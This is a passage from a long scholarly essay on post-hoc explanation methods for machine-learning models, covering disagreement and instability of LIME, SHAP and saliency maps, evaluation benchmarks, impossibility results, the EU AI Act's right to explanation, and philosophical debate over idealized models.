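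- On COMPAS records, which had seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for multiple defendants.
- On news articles, most pairs put fewer than 10% of the top 11 words in the same position.
- On photographs, LIME and Kernel SHAP ranked image patches almost identically, with a correlation of 0.90. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, ranked individual pixels with a correlation of 0.001.

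Explanations of a neural network disagreed about as much as explanations of logistic regression, or more. Krishna and colleagues showed practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations and asked how they would choose between them. In 86% of the answers, practitioners either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or said they had no idea.

Disagreement between explanations doesn't prove that any of them is wrong, because they may answer different questions. The four pairs of attributions for the lending model with income and debt were all correct for this reason. But the data scientists read every method as showing which features mattered most to the model, and two different rankings can't both be right about that. Agreement wouldn't prove much either, since two methods can share a mistake.

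### Explanations that change too easily

Another sign of trouble is an explanation that changes when almost nothing else does. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, measured this by searching near an input $x$ for the point $x'$ that changes the explanation most, relative to its distance:

$$\hat{L}(x)=\max_{\lVert x'-x\rVert\le\epsilon}\frac{\lVert e(x)-e(x')\rVert}{\lVert x-x'\rVert}$$

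Here $e(x)$ is the list of attributions for $x$, and $\epsilon$ limits how far the search can go. In one case, a network gave a photograph a 0.7308 probability of showing a bull mastiff. The search found an altered copy that looked the same and got 0.7307, but its saliency map was very different. Random noise was enough to change the explanations of handwritten digits, and LIME's changed dramatically. LIME and SHAP were generally less stable than methods that use gradients.

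Some of LIME's instability comes from its own random sampling, not from the primary model. *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?* (2024) points out that LIME draws a new random set of altered copies each time, so two runs on the same input can give different explanations.

Instability isn't always a fault, though. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola ask what an explanation should do if the model reacts to background noise. Someone debugging the model would want the explanation to show this, even if that made it less stable. A stable explanation can also be useless, since a program that gave every applicant the same attributions would get a perfect score of zero on this measure. In *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models* (2021), which used models simple enough that the right answer was known, LIME was the least stable of three methods and also the most accurate.

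Retraining can change an explanation too. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) describes a credit model that uses income and debt-to-income ratio, which are strongly correlated. If the lender retrains it 20 times on the same data with different random seeds, SHAP can rank income first for about half of the resulting models and debt-to-income ratio first for the rest. The paper reports unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets.

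A computer-checked proof shows that no ranking of factors can be faithful, stable and complete when equally accurate versions of a model differ in which factor they rely on more. Suppose two versions are equally accurate, but one relies more on income and the other more on the debt ratio. A faithful ranking must put income first for one version and the debt ratio first for the other. A stable ranking must be the same for both, and a complete ranking can't declare a tie.

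Caraker and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't show that SHAP misdescribes the model. SHAP's ranking changes because the models differ, as it should if the method is faithful. But the result undermines the inference from "income ranked first for this model" to "income matters most in this kind of lending". They propose averaging SHAP values over 25 or more retrained models and reporting ties between features that the average can't separate. However, a single model refused the applicant, and the average doesn't show which features that model relied on.

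### Randomised weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested whether saliency maps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, one layer at a time, from the output back to the input. After each step they made a new map for the same image and compared it with the original map.

Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed because their maps changed when the weights were randomized. Guided Backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients as they pass back through the network, failed. Guided GradCAM, which combines it with Grad-CAM, also failed. Their maps stayed almost the same even when every weight was random, and looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without using a trained network.

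Integrated Gradients maps still showed the outline of a bird after several layers had lost their learned weights, so a person would probably have accepted them. But the signs of the attributions were scrambled, and with signs included, the correlation with the original map fell to zero almost immediately.

In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels in the training data and trained new networks until they had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. These networks did no better than chance on new images, but Guided Backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten digit as evidence for its label.

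Later work supports the distinction between methods. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that every method it tested that leaves gradients unmodified responded to random weights. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied the same check to a new image classifier, found little similarity between the maps before and after the weights were randomized, and concluded that the highlighted regions are "indeed what the model sees". The check can't establish that, since an inaccurate map can also pass it.

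### A benchmark with a faulty assumption

A more direct test is the comprehensiveness test, which for a photograph means deleting the pixels that the explanation ranks highest. But a photograph full of blank patches is unlike anything in the training data, so the classifier may fail for that reason alone. To address this, Hooker and colleagues introduced a benchmark in 2019 called ROAR ("remove and retrain"), which deletes the top-ranked pixels from every image and trains a new classifier on what is left. If the new classifier is still accurate, the deleted pixels supposedly weren't important. Many popular methods did no better on ROAR than deleting pixels at random, which critics could reasonably take as strong evidence against those methods.

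In *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* (AAAI 2026), Cai, Ardoin and colleagues traced many of these poor scores to ROAR itself. An explanation is supposed to find the pixels that the original classifier used, but ROAR assumes that a good explanation finds every pixel that could help with the task. A new classifier can learn from pixels that the original did not use.

Negative attributions make this worse. Suppose a patch of grey fur is some evidence for "wolf" but stronger evidence for "husky". In a photograph of a wolf, the patch may get a negative attribution for "wolf" because it makes "husky" relatively more likely. ROAR deletes the pixels with the highest attributions first, so it leaves the fur in place, and the new classifier learns to recognise wolves from it. The better an explanation identifies such evidence, the more of it ROAR can leave in the images.

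Cai and colleagues reversed the procedure by keeping the top-ranked pixels, deleting the rest and retraining. They compared plain gradients, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients on three image datasets, with 90% of the pixels deleted. Under ROAR, all three methods did worse than random deletion, as Hooker and colleagues had found. Under the reversed test, Integrated Gradients did best every time. A version that needs less computation retrains only the network's last layer, so the retrained network stays closer to the classifier that the explanation describes.

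The old ROAR scores are therefore poor evidence that these methods are unfaithful. The new ranking needs some caution too. Cai and colleagues treat Integrated Gradients' first place as support for their test because theory led them to expect it, but the test should itself help establish whether the theory is a good guide. Integrated Gradients also did badly on one of their larger networks. Their score measures how much more accurate the classifier is with the top-ranked pixels kept than with them removed. Integrated Gradients scored 21.5 on ResNet50, an older image network, but only 3.3, close to random, on a newer kind called a Swin transformer. Adding noise and averaging raised its score to about 30 on both.

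They suggest one possible cause with the function $f(x_1,x_2)=(x_1-x_2)^2$. The output is 0 at the point (1, 1), at the reference point (0, 0), and everywhere on the straight line between them. Integrated Gradients adds up slopes along that line, so it gives both features an attribution of 0. Yet changing either feature alone from 1 to 0 changes the output from 0 to 1. Shapley values measured against the same reference point are also 0 for both features.

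### What attributions can't tell you

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that this kind of failure is general. Their theorem covers methods with two properties, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. The first, which they call completeness, is that the attributions are additive, as Shapley values are. The second, which they call linearity, is that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function.

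Suppose a lender's model scores people on income alone. An applicant gets 0.6 and the average score is 0.5, so completeness requires income's attribution to equal the difference, +0.1, whether the score rises or falls with income near hers. The positive number only compares her with other people, though she might read it as a sign that earning more would help. Linearity extends the argument to models with many features. For any attribution and any behaviour near the applicant, some model has both, because one can leave the model unchanged near her and change it elsewhere until it gives the required attribution.

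Bilodeau and colleagues state the result in terms of a user who looks at the attribution and guesses between two possible behaviours, such as "the score rises with income" and "the score falls with income". Sensitivity and specificity are the chances of guessing right in the two cases, each taken for the worst possible model. For every way of guessing from the attribution,

$$\text{specificity}+\text{sensitivity}\le 1$$

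A coin flip reaches 1 without using the attribution. The theorem assumes that features vary continuously, that some reference cases lie outside the neighbourhood in question, and that the models can take many shapes, as neural networks can. It doesn't apply to linear models, for which most attribution methods give correct answers.

A worst case might be rare in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments. They trained ten neural networks on each of several standard datasets and tested whether explanation methods could show if raising a feature would increase the output, and if the output responds to that feature at all. They found the correct answers by moving the feature up and down and running the network each time. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing on both questions. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME could do better on simple tables, but on images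 every method was close to random guessing.

These mistakes can affect real decisions. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an entry requirement had no effect on the measured benefit of treatment. They recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then querying the model repeatedly to find out. In the postcode example, one would change the postcode and see whether the decision changes.

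Attributions are more reliable for simple models. Jessica, a contributor to a statistics blog, reported on a talk about this by the computer scientist Ulrike von Luxburg. If a model adds up separate effects of each feature, SHAP provably recovers those effects. If features interact, an extended version of SHAP can recover the model by adding terms for groups of features, but the number of possible groups doubles with each new feature, and the explanation soon becomes as hard to read as the model. The guarantees therefore hold mostly for models that people could have understood without an explanation.

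### When the provider chooses the explanation

Everything so far assumes that whoever runs the explanation method wants a correct answer. Bordt, Finck, Raidl and von Luxburg think this is often false. Their paper *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) distinguishes cooperative settings, such as a developer debugging a model, from adversarial ones, where the people giving and receiving the explanation want different things. For example, a refused loan applicant may want to challenge the bank's decision, while the bank would prefer an explanation that gives her no grounds to.

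The bank doesn't have to lie. It can choose the method, the settings, the reference cases and even the primary model, and each choice can change the explanation. Bordt and colleagues give several examples:

- On a standard credit dataset with 20 features, each applicant had more than 100 different counterfactual explanations.
- Fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for one credit model also worked for another, even when both models had made the same decision.
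- On medical data, two models agreed on 94% of patients, but their SHAP explanations could differ even for patients on whom they agreed.
- In a made-up example with two groups of people, comparing someone with her own group instead of the whole population moved almost all the credit from one feature to the other.

Researchers have also shown that a provider can deliberately manipulate explanations. Bordt and colleagues think the ordinary choices involved in producing an explanation are harder to police, because each is defensible. An outside examiner could check whether an explanation is consistent with the model only by querying the model, but then she could test it for discrimination directly and ignore the explanation.

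They conclude that a complicated model has no "unique, true reason" for a decision. This goes too far if it means that all explanations are equally good. The income-only lender doesn't use postcodes, so a notice that blames the applicant's postcode is false. But there is no unique way to divide the credit among the features that a model does use. For the lender that checks both income and debt, the bank could truthfully report a split of 0.5 and 0.5 or one of 0.12 and 0.72, and a rule against false reasons wouldn't stop it from choosing whichever suits it.

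### What European law now requires

Bordt and colleagues read the draft of the EU's AI Act as creating no general duty to explain decisions, even for high-risk systems. They also found no general right to an explanation in the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. The GDPR gives people some rights over fully automated decisions, but an explanation of a particular decision appears only in a recital, which is less binding than the articles.

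Article 86 of the adopted AI Act contains a right to explanation. According to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 86 AI Act Right to explanation of individual decision-making*, it covers decisions based on most of the high-risk systems listed in an annex to the Act. The right applies when a decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person and that person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation using the system must then give them "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of "the main elements of the decision taken". An opinion piece from AlgoSoc argues that the right matters only where the GDPR doesn't already provide one.

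The starting date of the right to an explanation is less clear. It was originally 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 then postponed many duties for high-risk systems, including those used in credit assessment, to 2 December 2027, as the National Law Review reports. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* says the delay covers the first three sections of Chapter III, and the European Commission's *Article 86* page places the right in Chapter IX. On that reading, the delay does not cover the right, which has applied since August 2026. But the postponed sections include the rules for deciding which systems count as high-risk, so people may find it hard to use the right before December 2027.

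US lenders must give reasons that accurately describe the factors they considered. Article 86 of the EU AI Act requires an explanation of the "main elements" of a decision but doesn't specify how to identify them, so a bank could presumably choose among several defensible attributions.

### When no simple model is accurate enough

Rudin would avoid most of these problems by using interpretable models instead of black boxes. But for some data, no interpretable model may work equally well. Krishna and colleagues assume that complex models are often more accurate. Rudin grants that deep learning has brought major gains in computer vision, and that some high-stakes task might need a complete black box, though she hadn't come across such a task.

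Rudin's best evidence comes from tables where each column already means something. A photograph is a grid of pixel values, and no short list of rules about pixels will recognise a husky. Text poses much the same problem, and nobody has a readable model that does what a large language model does. Rudin replies that designers can build some interpretability into image networks without losing accuracy, for example by having them compare parts of an image with typical cases. This helps only partly, because people can follow the comparison but not the numbers behind it, and Wei and colleagues' surrogate has the same limit.

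Bordt and colleagues are also critical of post-hoc explanations, but they warn that requiring interpretable models "may impede innovations". They knew of no research on whether a provider could game an interpretable model.

Rudin proposes banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions wherever an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker version would only require sellers to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are. Either rule would favour simple models for parole and probably for credit. For a scan or a long document, an institution may have to choose between a black box with imperfect explanations, a less accurate model and no model at all. Some philosophers defend the imperfect explanations as idealised models, like those scientists use knowing that they are partly false.

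## Whether an inaccurate explanation can still give understanding

Defenders of post-hoc methods mostly accept Rudin's point that an explanation model must be wrong somewhere, but reply that such a model can still help people understand a classifier, as false models do in science. Whether they are right depends on which part of the explanation is false and whether anyone knows where it fails.

### The rationalization objection

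In *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (2021), Babic, Gerke and colleagues object that post-hoc explanations give reasons that are "not necessarily the actual reasons behind those predictions". A doctor who reads one may wrongly think she understands the system better, which they call "ersatz understanding". They are criticizing regulators who might require explanations before a company could sell a medical AI system. They prefer clinical trials, since doctors already prescribe drugs without knowing how the trials worked. They make an exception for researchers who use approximations of a model to form hypotheses and then test them.

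Fleisher calls this the rationalization objection and reconstructs it as an argument with three premises:

1. The explanation model computes a different function from the primary model.
2. The explanation model is imperfectly accurate, meaning that it sometimes gives a different output from the primary model.
3. An explanation model with both of these defects probably doesn't give a significant degree of understanding.

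The conclusion is that post-hoc explanations don't give significant understanding. This is weaker than the charge of ersatz understanding because it allows that people learn something, though not enough to be useful. Fleisher chose the weaker version because it is easier to defend and would still be damaging. He accepts the first two premises and rejects the third.

Fleisher's version leaves out part of the original complaint. Babic and colleagues say that the stated reasons may not be the real ones, which is a charge of unfaithfulness. The second premise is only about fidelity, meaning agreement between outputs, though Fleisher calls this "faithfulness". So even if he is right that a model with both defects can give understanding, anyone defending a particular explanation still has to show that it identifies the right factors.

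### How false models explain

On Fleisher's account, someone understands why a thing happened if she accepts an explanation that contains information about causal patterns and she can use that information. A causal pattern is a regularity in how one thing responds when we change another and hold the rest fixed, and it can have exceptions. Understanding comes in degrees. A student who has learned Newton's physics partly understands why objects fall, but a physicist who works on relativity understands it better.

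His main example is the ideal gas law, $PV=nRT$, which relates the pressure $P$, volume $V$ and temperature $T$ of an amount $n$ of gas, with a constant $R$. It treats the molecules as if they took up no space and didn't attract each other. No real gas is like that. The van der Waals equation corrects for both errors:

$$\Bigl(P+\frac{an^2}{V^2}\Bigr)(V-nb)=nRT$$

Here $a$ accounts for the attraction between molecules and $b$ for the space they take up. The corrected equation is more accurate, but students still study the simpler law, which ignores both, and they seem to learn something about gases from it. Fleisher argues that false assumptions like these, including LIME's, aid understanding in three ways.

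The simplifications in a post-hoc explanation make a model easy enough to follow. Nobody can trace a calculation through billions of connections, but a person could work out LIME's weighted sum with pen and paper. Fleisher concedes that being easy to follow proves little by itself, since anyone can write down a simple model that is false.

A false assumption can also show what makes no difference. The ideal gas law assumes that molecules do not interact. Physicists know this is false and take it to mean that the interactions hardly matter under the conditions in question. Similarly, LIME greys out the parts of a photograph that it treats as unimportant, although the network may make some use of them. If the animal is grey and only the snow is left, a developer can see that the network went wrong by relying mainly on the snow.

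Finally, a false assumption can leave out something that does matter to make another pattern easier to see. Vampire bats feed regurgitated blood to other bats that failed to find food that night. Biologists explain this with a repeated game in which returning favours benefits a bat in the long run. Their model assumes an infinite population that reproduces asexually. Population size and sexual reproduction both affect how bats evolve, but including them would hide this benefit. In the same way, Fleisher says, LIME leaves out what would happen if an applicant were very different. For a refused applicant, learning that a slightly higher income would help is more useful than a description of the whole model.

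The last two comparisons are weaker than they look. Physicists set the interactions to zero because they can calculate that the effect is small, whereas LIME sets some coefficients to zero because the user asked for only ten patches. The eleventh patch gets a zero even if it matters almost as much as the tenth. The choice of grey can also produce a zero. Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2018) point out in *Explaining Explanations in AI* that comparing an image with a grey one makes grey pixels look as if they have no effect, so a patch of grey fur could get a coefficient near zero even if the network relies on it.

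LIME switches features on and off, but a salary can't be switched off. The program has to compare it with some other salary, and Mittelstadt and colleagues say it is unclear how to choose one. The resulting coefficient doesn't necessarily show what a small raise would do.

Fleisher's argument also has a gap. The third premise is that a model with both defects *probably* gives no significant understanding, and a few successes wouldn't refute that. He admits that successful uses of current methods may be rare, because the methods often disagree and people can manipulate some of them. His argument does succeed against the view that post-hoc explanation is misguided in principle, but it doesn't show how often LIME or SHAP succeeds today.

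### Knowing where the explanation fails

Physicists know when the ideal gas law fails and by how much. For one mole of carbon dioxide at 27°C, it gives a pressure within 1% of the van der Waals figure in a 25-litre container, but about 25% above it in a half-litre container.

We can do the same for the lending model with income and debt, because there are only four kinds of applicant. A real model has far too many possible inputs for this. LIME's measure of fit is an overall figure, which doesn't show how far from the applicant the fit holds. The lender could find out by running its model on cases increasingly different from hers. Mittelstadt and colleagues say researchers in explainable AI generally avoid this work.

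An applicant has much less chance of finding out that an explanation is inaccurate. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee, 2024) studies an auditor who can collect a model's decisions and their explanations and check whether they are consistent. If the model uses many features, the auditor may need an impractically large number of queries. The number depends heavily on how large a region each explanation covers. If the region is tiny, the auditor will rarely see a second case in it to check the explanation against.

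This is why Mittelstadt and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from Fleisher, although they also compare post-hoc explanations to scientific models. Engineers use Newton's physics every day, but they know that satellite navigation needs corrections from relativity. Someone given an approximation of a classifier likewise needs to know where it is reliable, where it fails and where it is untested. Without this knowledge, they argue, the approximation is at best incomprehensible and at worst misleading. They think approximations can be very useful to experts who know the limits, but doubt that they help the people affected by a decision. For those people they prefer counterfactual explanations, which the same three researchers had proposed a year earlier.

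Fleisher replies that philosophers of science have already shown that idealized models can give understanding. That is true, but it doesn't answer the point about who receives the model. In *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2020), the philosopher Andrés Páez also finds the comparison with science encouraging, provided someone adapts the models to their intended users. A chemist who uses the gas law has learned when not to use it, while a loan applicant with a bar chart of attributions usually hasn't had any such training.

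### Idealization or mistake

The postcode rule is a mistake by Fleisher's own definition, although it seems to have the signs of an idealization. The rule "approve if the postcode is in the north" is simple, sets the effect of every other factor to zero, and matches 90% of the lender's decisions. But the lender uses only income, which is one of the factors the rule sets to zero. Changing an applicant's postcode doesn't change the decision, so the rule doesn't isolate any causal pattern in the lender's model.

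The rule "approve if income is high" is a better candidate for giving understanding when the lender checks both income and debt. It leaves out debt, but income does affect the decisions, and we know that the rule works wherever high incomes go with low debts. It resembles the gas law in both respects.

LIME would avoid the postcode mistake because it changes features separately and runs the lender's model on the results. An explanation model fitted only to past decisions can easily make that mistake.

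Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, thinks that Fleisher shows what LIME and SHAP aim for but not whether they achieve it. She contrasts the gas law with a Dutch government model of nitrogen pollution. Both contain a deliberate falsehood, but the one in the nitrogen model distorted something that mattered. To save computation, the model treated nitrogen from roads as spreading only 5 km, while nitrogen from farms travelled much further. It therefore attributed too much of the pollution to farms, and its makers later removed the assumption.

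Sullivan turns the difference into tests. Let $b$ be the primary model and $e$ the explanation model. The "map" test requires the two to give the same output for every input, $b(x)=e(x)$. The "elimination" test takes the features that the explanation treats as irrelevant, removes any of them from the input, and requires the primary model's decision to stay the same:

$$b(X-Y)=b(X)\quad\text{for every } Y\subset I_e$$

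Here $X$ is the full set of features and $I_e$ is the set that is irrelevant according to the explanation. Sullivan also considers looser versions that an explanation only has to pass with some probability. The postcode rule would pass a map test that required 80% agreement, but it would fail the elimination test if someone removed income.

She concludes that LIME and SHAP fail as idealizations of this kind. Neither agrees perfectly with the primary model, and in one comparison she cites, even the best method reached only about 85% agreement. But perfect agreement is too strict a standard, since the gas law wouldn't meet it at high pressure either. Elimination is a better test, but her evidence there is indirect. She knew of no experiment that had run this test, and inferred from successful attempts to manipulate LIME and SHAP that they don't reliably pass it. The sufficiency test is close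 to the elimination test, since it removes everything the explanation leaves out.

Sullivan also asks what an explanation is for. Advice on getting a loan next time can reasonably leave out race or gender, even if one of them was the main reason for the refusal, because the applicant can't act on it. But the lender has to present it as advice, because calling it the explanation for the decision would hide the discrimination.

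### What scientists can learn

Oh (2024), in *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability*, defends a narrower use. Scientists often train a model because they want to learn about what the data describe, such as a disease or a climate system. Oh argues that an approximate explanation of the model can help with this if researchers combine it with what they already know and test what it suggests, a process Oh calls "mediated understanding". The explanation only has to be true within limits that the researchers state openly, which Oh calls "bounded factivity".

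The main example is a study of type 2 diabetes by Klein and colleagues. They trained models on stained images of pancreas tissue and used several explanation methods to see what the models relied on. Most research on the disease concentrates on beta cells, which make insulin. The best model relied instead on two other cell types and on nerve structures. The explanations also highlighted fat cells. The researchers then measured the tissue directly and found that, after controlling for age, sex and body mass index, the islets (clusters of hormone-producing cells) were significantly closer to fat cells in patients with diabetes.

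The measurements support the finding whether or not the explanations described the model correctly, and an unfaithful explanation could have led to the same discovery by luck. The example is therefore good evidence that explanations can suggest useful hypotheses, which Babic and colleagues had already allowed, but poor evidence that they give understanding of the model. Oh acknowledges relying on a single case and having no way to measure the "bounds" in bounded factivity. Without such a measure, it is hard to say when an explanation has gone outside them.

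Two years later, Oh and Jin (2026) took a more cautious position in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*. They argue that even if a model predicts the world accurately and an explanation describes the model faithfully, this doesn't show how the world works, because nobody has checked whether the model reaches its predictions in the same way as the world produces the outcomes. For example, a bank's model might predict defaults very well from postcodes, and an explanation might correctly report this, but it wouldn't follow that living in a particular postcode causes anyone to default.

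Better predictions and more faithful explanations wouldn't close this gap, because neither involves an experiment on the borrowers. Oh and Jin conclude that explanations can suggest hypotheses, but that even these need some support from outside the model, such as existing theory or a way to test them.

### What doctors and other users gain

Hatherley, Aastrup Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, claim that explanations can help doctors predict what a system will do, make more accurate decisions with it, and justify those decisions to others. They argue that none of these benefits requires an exact copy of the system's reasoning. We already rely on human experts whose explanations often don't match how they reached their judgements.

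The best evidence Hatherley and colleagues cite on accuracy is a 2024 study by Senoner and colleagues, in which radiologists looking for lung lesions in chest X-rays were 4.7 percentage points more accurate with heat maps than with the black-box system alone. Radiologists with heat maps were also more likely to follow the system when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong. Hatherley and colleagues also cite a 2021 study by Wang and Yin, in which explanations helped people predict how a model's output would change when its input changed.

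They also report studies with opposite results. In one, explanations containing no information produced about as much trust as real ones. In another, explanations sometimes made people more likely to accept a system's answer without checking it. In a third, explanations made the team of human and AI perform worse. Hatherley and colleagues suggest remedies such as making doctors record their own judgement before seeing the system's answer.

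Part of the variation may come from whether an explanation adds anything to what people can already see. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalyses two experiments. In one, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews, and all three types of explanation reliably improved their decisions. In the other, people judged whether a text was positive or negative, which most people can do without help. The explanations in that experiment contained almost no useful information beyond what people were already using. The paper suggests measuring in advance how much explanations could add, by first testing people without them.

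*Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), another study of fake reviews, warns that explanations faithful to the model can seem opaque or arbitrary to users, and that explanations users find helpful may have little to do with what the model did.

Better decisions don't prove better understanding, because Jacovi and Goldberg's imaginary system would also have made its users more accurate, even though its highlights were meaningless. Wang and Yin's result is more relevant, because predicting the effect of a change is the kind of ability that Fleisher counts as understanding. But such a result depends on the test cases, since someone who believed the postcode rule would do well unless the test included enough applicants whose postcodes and incomes didn't have the usual relationship.

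### What a defender has to show

In *Living with Uncertainty* (2024), Uwe Peters describes how developers can check whether the features in an explanation affect a model's output. They can hide those features and see if performance falls, change one feature at a time, add noise, compare several explanation methods, or repeat the explanation on other models trained with the same data. Peters thinks a combination of checks can justify confidence, though none is foolproof.

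Changing a feature and running the model again is a more direct check than comparing explanation methods or retrained models, because only the first tests the model itself.

Suppose a lender tells a refused applicant that the reason was her debt. To defend that explanation, the lender should show that lowering her debt, with everything else fixed, would have changed the decision or at least raised her score. It should also vary the features that the explanation leaves out, to check whether any of them mattered more, and say over what range of incomes and debts the explanation holds. If it claims that such explanations help applicants understand its decisions, it should test whether applicants who read them can better predict decisions on new applications, including ones with unusual combinations of income and debt. Fleisher himself says that a lender who blames low income owes the applicant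 a true account of what drove the decision.

Researchers looking for something to measure in pancreas tissue can accept a much less reliable explanation, because they will discover a bad lead when they take the measurement. A hospital that only wants more accurate X-ray readings needs a trial with its own radiologists. A good result could justify using the heat maps even if nobody understood the network any better.

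All of these checks assume that the model stays the same while people examine it. That assumption fails if a developer retrains the model because of what an explanation showed.

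## How an explanation can change the model it describes

An explanation can affect the model it describes when the model makes a decision or when training sets its weights. LIME and SHAP have no effect at either point unless someone acts on their results. But people do act on them, and researchers have designed training methods that rely on explanations.

### Two conditions

Let $f_\theta$ be the primary model with weights $\theta$, and let $e$ be an explanation of its output for the input $x$. The first condition is that the output for a given input must be the same whatever the explanation contains:

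$$f_\theta(x,e)=f_\theta(x,e')\quad\text{for every } x,\ e \text{ and } e'$$

The second condition is that training must not use any signal from the explanation. If $T$ is the whole process that produces the weights, different explanations must lead to the same weights:

$$T(e)=T(e')$$

The whole process includes collecting the data and choosing among several trained models. If any step is random, both sides of the comparison have to use the same random numbers.

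A model can meet the first condition but not the second. This happens, for example, when a lender retrains its model after reading last year's explanations and the new model takes only income and debt as inputs.

LIME and SHAP do not change a model that has finished training. They use only its inputs and outputs (Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues, 2023, *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*). Neither method adjusts the weights, and the network has no way to take the explanation as input. Saliency maps also leave the model unchanged. They use the same backward pass as training but skip the step that updates the weights. A model that keeps learning from every input it receives would be an exception, because it would also learn from the altered copies of the input that LIME gives it.

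*Emergent, not Immanent* (Morreale, Serrà and Mitsufuji, 2026) criticises explainable AI for tacitly assuming that its tools and their users have a "negligible epistemic effect" on what they explain. It draws on the philosopher Karen Barad, who argues that a measuring apparatus helps to produce what it measures. For a frozen model, this is a fair criticism of how people think about explanations, but it doesn't show that the model changes. Attributions depend on the comparison group, so there is no single attribution to find inside the model, but an applicant's score is the same whichever group the program uses. The assumption of a negligible effect is much less safe once people use the explanation to change the model.

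### Two experiments

Researchers can test whether an explanation influences a decision by swapping the explanation while keeping the input fixed. They can test whether the explanation changes with the model by changing which factor the model uses.

With LIME and a frozen network, the swap can't change the output, but it may change what a person does with it. *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons* (Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues, 2020) reports a swap of this kind with 106 people. The participants watched an AI supposedly learn to recognise grids of nine squares in which both top corners were white. Everyone saw the same 30 grids, predictions and correct labels, and the accuracy of the predictions rose from 50% to 100%. One group saw no explanations. A second saw red dots that settled on the two top corners, and a third saw dots that settled on two squares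 at the top right, indicating the wrong rule. Wrong explanations reduced people's trust even when the predictions were right. If a doctor can overrule a system, such a change in trust could change the diagnosis without changing the system's output.

For the second experiment, researchers need a way to change what a model relies on. In *Right for the Right Reasons*, Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017) made small colour images that a network could classify by either of two rules. In one class, the four corners had the same colour and the middle three pixels of the top row all had different colours. In the other class, neither was true. The network consistently learned the corner rule, and both LIME and gradients highlighted the corners. When Ross and colleagues penalised the network for relying on the corners, it switched to the top-row rule and the large gradients moved to the top row. The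 penalty directly reduced the gradients at the corners, so that drop is weak evidence that the explanation followed the model. The rise in the top row is better evidence, because the penalty didn't apply there.

LIME did badly in another experiment by Ross and colleagues. They combined two datasets so that each record had four measurements of a flower and 30 of a tumour, and either set helped to predict the label. The network was right 92% of the time on average, but only 81% when they removed the flower measurements from the test records, so it was relying on them. Gradients showed this, but LIME found only one important feature, a tumour measurement. Ross and colleagues suggest that this kind of data may be unusually hard for LIME, which works best when it can hide a few meaningful pieces of the input.

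*GridVQA-X* (2026) describes two models that would suit this experiment. Both work with images and text, but one learned to use the positions of objects and the other to exploit statistical cues planted in the data. An explanation method would fail if it explained both models the same way.

### Penalties for using the wrong features

The penalty that made the network switch rules is a direct way of putting an explanation into training. Ross and colleagues trained their networks to minimise this loss:

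$$L=-\sum_{n,k}y_{nk}\log\hat y_{nk}+\lambda_1\sum_{n,d}\Bigl(A_{nd}\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_k\log\hat y_{nk}\Bigr)^2+\lambda_2\sum_i\theta_i^2$$

The first term penalises wrong answers. Here $y_{nk}$ is 1 if example $n$ belongs to class $k$ and 0 otherwise, and $\hat y_{nk}$ is the probability the network gives that class. The second term penalises wrong reasons. A person sets $A_{nd}$ to 1 if feature $d$ should be irrelevant to example $n$, and the term grows with the gradient for those features. The last term keeps the weights small.

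Suppose a lender scores applicants as $a \times \text{income} + b \times \text{postcode}$, where income is 1 if high, postcode is 1 if northern, and each is 0 otherwise. If the people with high incomes in the training data are exactly those who live in the north, any weights that add up to 1 fit the data perfectly. Keeping the weights small favours 1/2 for each, while a strong penalty on the postcode gradient pushes $a$ close to 1 and $b$ close to 0. The two models agree on all the training data, but a new applicant from the south with a high income scores 1/2 with the first and about 1 with the second.

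Ross and colleagues tested the penalty on handwritten digits with a grey square in one corner. The shade of the square indicated the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. Without the penalty, the network classified 99.6% of the training images correctly but only 55% of the test images. With the penalty, its accuracy on the test images was close to the 96% that the same kind of network reaches on ordinary digits.

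However, a network could have a gradient near zero at every training example and still use the forbidden feature. Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, therefore penalise the largest gradient anywhere in a region around each example, where only the irrelevant features vary. Finding the exact maximum takes too much computation, so they approximate it by sampling random points, searching for a bad point or calculating an upper bound. They compared average accuracy with accuracy on the group of images where each model did worst:

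| Training method | Skin lesions, average | Skin lesions, worst group | Plants, average | Plants, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 82.0% | 51.7% | 70.8% | 52.5% |
| Original penalty | 72.5% | 63.0% | 74.5% | 64.8% |
| Largest gradient, by sampling | 87.3% | 78.2% | 67.2% | 66.5% |
| Largest gradient, by searching | 85.7% | 66.7% | 79.6% | 79.2% |
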